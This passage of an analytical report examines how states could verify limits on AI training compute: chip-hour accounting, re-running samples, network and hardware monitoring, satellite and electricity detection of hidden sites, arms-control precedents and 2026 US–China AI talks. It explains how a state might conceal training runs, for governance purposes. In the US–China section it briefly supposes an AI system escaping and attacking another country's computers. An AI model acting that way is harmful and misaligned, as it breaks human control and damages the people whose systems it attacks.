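| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A low limit may be safer if everyone keeps to it, but it is much harder to check. If the limit were 10^27 floating-point operations, inspectors could concentrate on huge sites that would have to run for months. At 10^24, they would have to worry about any group of a thousand chips.

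Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the data centre then shows that too few unconfirmed chip-hours are left for a violation. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million of these at 40% utilisation, so inspectors can rule out such a run at that site once they have confirmed 68% of the hours. To rule out a run of 10^24, they would have to confirm about 97%.

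The inspectors can't rely on the state's figure for utilisation. If its engineers secretly reach 60%, a run of 10^25 operations takes only 4.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors have to confirm 79% of the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the best achievable utilisation among the quantities researchers still need to learn to estimate.

Small gaps at many sites also add up. Suppose 200 sites have 10,000 chips each, and inspectors can account for only 99% of the chip-hours at each site. Over 90 days, 43 million chip-hours would go unexplained, enough for six training runs of 10^25 operations each if the sites could work together efficiently. Inspectors therefore have to keep accounts for the whole country and carry unexplained hours over from one period to the next.

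### Checking the declared work

Inspectors can check an entry in the register by rerunning a piece of the work and seeing whether the result matches. If a third of the declared hours at a site were false, ten random pieces would include at least one false entry 98% of the time. But a state could hide a training run of 10^24 operations among 21.6 million chip-hours by falsifying only about 3% of them, and inspectors would then need to check 71 pieces for a 90% chance of finding a false entry.

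Inspectors need to see the code and data to run them again. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Even there, a state might submit invented work designed to pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. AI programs also don't always give the same result twice, so inspectors need to know how large a difference can occur without cheating.

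Inspectors could instead watch the data that chips exchange. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices that both sides have vetted to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to fingerprint all the data going into and out of a group of chips, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence, so inspectors would still need other tools to tell whether the work was legal.

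States could also limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, whereas a model that answers users sends out only short texts. Scher and Thiergart describe 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run a chatbot, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. This is probably the best option for rival states in the near term, because inspectors don't have to see any code. It would become less effective if engineers learned to train models with much less communication.

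Finally, security features built into a chip might log its work very accurately, but the state under inspection would have to trust whoever designed the chip. That is a serious obstacle for Chinese data centres full of American chips. A separate secure processor could do the same job from beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

| Check | What it requires | Readiness |
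|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Access to the data centre | Possible now |
| Limiting connections | Access and monitoring, but no code | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running samples | A data centre that both sides trust | Needs research and construction |
| Monitoring the network | Devices that both sides have vetted | Needs research and testing |
| Adding a secure processor | New hardware beside each chip | Under two years for one design, on a 2024 estimate |
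| Features inside the chip | Secure chips, perhaps replacing old ones | Needs research |

### Looking for undeclared sites

Even if all these checks work perfectly, they can miss a data centre that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of any agreement. They write that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

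Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power, nearly all of which turns into heat, but it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to find this way because it needs only the kind of cooling that many hotels and hospitals have.

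In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested image-recognition software that found every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Four is a very small number, and an intelligence agency with better images might find smaller sites. But the owners of those sites weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

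Electricity records could also reveal a hidden site, because a large training run draws steady power day and night. According to an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. US officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that electricity records can't distinguish AI training from other computing such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would cause a false alarm. Until one does, unusual electricity use is a good reason to inspect a site, but it is weak grounds for accusing a state of breaking the limit.

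Workers are harder to disguise, because a large training run needs many of them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the system broke down unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites these figures and examines whether a state could hide training in an underwater data center. Teague and colleagues found that the need for hands-on repairs was the greatest obstacle to training there, and that satellites would be most likely to spot such a site during construction and maintenance. They think states are more likely to cheat using buildings on land.

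Anyone involved in a violation could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays insiders 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But a state, unlike a bank, can imprison its whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that talking to an inspector doesn't draw suspicion.

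The million chips that may be unaccounted for are roughly the most a state could hide today. If one state had all of them and could use them together, it would reach even the limit of 10^27 operations in 29 days. This is very unlikely, since many of the chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, hidden sites would also be limited to old chips.

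### Combining the methods

No single method is reliable, but several weak ones together can have a good chance of revealing a hidden site. Suppose that satellites have a 30% chance of revealing it, electricity records 40%, and insiders 50%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, all three miss the site with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so at least one reveals it with probability 0.79. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in another.

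In practice, the detection methods may all miss the same states, because a state that takes secrecy seriously will probably disguise the building, the power supply and the payroll together. Suppose that half of cheating states are careless and half are careful, and that the methods perform as follows against each group.

| | Satellites | Electricity | Insiders | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
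| Careless state | 55% | 70% | 85% | 98% |
| Careful state | 5% | 10% | 15% | 27% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 63% |

Each method's average success rate is unchanged, but the combined rate has fallen from 79% to 63%. It is only 27% against the careful state, the one other countries most need to catch. An exercise in which one team hides a site and another looks for it would be a better guide than testing the three methods separately. Wasil and colleagues recommend such exercises.

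Speed also matters, and Wasil and colleagues want violations to be detected before the state has gained a meaningful advantage. With 10,000 chips, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 29 days, so an inspector who comes once a year will usually arrive after it has finished. Closing the site won't undo the breach, because the state may already have copied the model elsewhere. Continuous monitoring is therefore much more useful than occasional visits, at least for sites that inspectors know about.

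### What the main reports recommend

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of checking a limit on AI training by how much cooperation they need. States can use five alone: satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require another state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The remaining two depend on chips that report their location or any banned use. Governments have decades of experience with the first five methods, but nobody knows how well the chips would work.

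Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which they consider less reliable. They say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. For example, an inspector who can count the chips in a data centre doesn't need the chips to report their location.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in a working paper for RAND. Three are technical: secure chips, network devices, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and that using several would protect against the failure of any one. States could start on the last three with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how effective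 they would be. States will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The reports agree that this work can begin before the technology is ready. They disagree most clearly about satellites. Wasil and colleagues consider them especially promising for finding concealed sites, while Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement. How useful satellites would be depends on the limit. To enforce a limit of 10^27, inspectors would mainly look for sites with around 100,000 chips, and satellites would help a great deal. To enforce a limit of 10^24, they would need to find sites that satellites mostly miss.

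Baker and colleagues' fairly hopeful conclusion also covers only violations that use thousands of chips for several months. A 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips for a month is outside that range. Their report therefore supports the view that states could eventually verify a high limit, but not the lowest one.

### What older treaties suggest

States have had to solve similar problems in arms control. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses a database at Uppsala University of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

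A study of treaties found that who inspects depends largely on the number of parties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and international institutions inspected them in 5%. In treaties with more members, institutions carried out the inspections in 47% of cases. Institutions also used cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

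All ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar equipment come from two-party treaties, as do all seven that forbid concealment. Such clauses would be valuable in an AI agreement because they make hiding a breach. Without one, a state that covers its cooling equipment can say it is only protecting its privacy.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for AI that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. It would automatically send inspectors when readings were unusual, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

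This is a sensible design for an agreement with many members, but an automatic trigger works well only if false alarms are rare, and the false-alarm rate for power monitoring is unknown. The database also covers only what states agreed to, so it can't show whether the agreements worked. Mutual inspection may be common between two states because it catches cheating, or because neither would accept anything else. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the two-party pattern, at least at first.

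AI also differs from weapons in ways that would make inspection harder. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the people best able to spot a violation may not want the job. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have barely changed since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every year or two.

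### Commercial and military secrets

The most immediate objection to inspections is that no state will let a rival into the buildings where it keeps its most valuable secrets. An inspector who can see a company's code may be able to steal it. Military data centres are even more sensitive, because a rival could use knowledge of where they are and how they work in a war.

Inspectors can do part of their job without seeing any code, by counting chips, measuring power and limiting connections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar checks under the INF Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it. The comparison has limits, because a trained model fits on a few disks and can be moved without a truck. An inspector at the gate of a data centre could make sure that no chips left, but would learn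 little about what they had been used for.

Military sites remain the hardest case. If an agreement exempts them, a state can move its training there. If it covers them, generals on both sides will object. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such matters out of their analysis but acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do.

An agreement could at least discourage states from refusing inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something, and that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the state had turned them away. This would avoid some disputes like the one over Russia's missile, in which the accuser couldn't publish its evidence. But it would also give states a reason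 to demand access they knew a rival couldn't grant, so the agreement would need to limit what inspectors may ask for.

### Falling compute needs and small sites

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a state could train it without breaking a limit of 10^25. If the parties lowered the limit to 10^24, a thousand chips could exceed it in a month, and inspectors would have far more sites to check. Faster chips also make inspection harder, because the same compute fits in a smaller building.

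Supporters of a limit usually reply that if an agreement holds for five years before checking becomes too difficult, people have five more years to learn how to make AI safe. States could also restrict research into more efficient training, which would slow the decline. But a research ban is much harder to check than a limit on compute, because people can develop good ideas without a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten mention such bans only as a subject for future work. Nobody has yet shown how much time a limit would provide, and the case for one depends heavily on this.

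A state could also spread a large run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a training run that none could do alone, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Spreading out the chips would weaken satellite monitoring more than a register of chips, because inspectors can count a thousand chips as easily in ten buildings as in one, provided they knew about the chips when they left the factory. Slow connections between sites also make training less efficient, and every extra site needs staff who might reveal the run.

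These replies work best if tracking begins early, because inspectors will later have to find every chip sold before there is a register.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are discussing AI safety, but they are far from agreeing to limit training. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

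Describing the plans on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such alerts could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, but they would reveal only what a government chose to report.

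Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced warm words and a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

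Bessent reported the most specific result, saying afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. Such an agreement would be even harder to check than a limit on training. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program ordered it, and an officer who approves whatever the program suggests would satisfy the wording.

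Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the two countries' improved relations.

To enforce its chip export controls, the United States needs to know where chips are and who is renting them. Inspectors would need the same information under an AI agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export controls to try out tools for a future agreement, such as timing chips' responses and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. This would test the tools realistically, because smugglers have good reason to defeat them. But China would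 first see the tools used to deny it chips, and might not want to accept them later as a neutral way of checking both sides.
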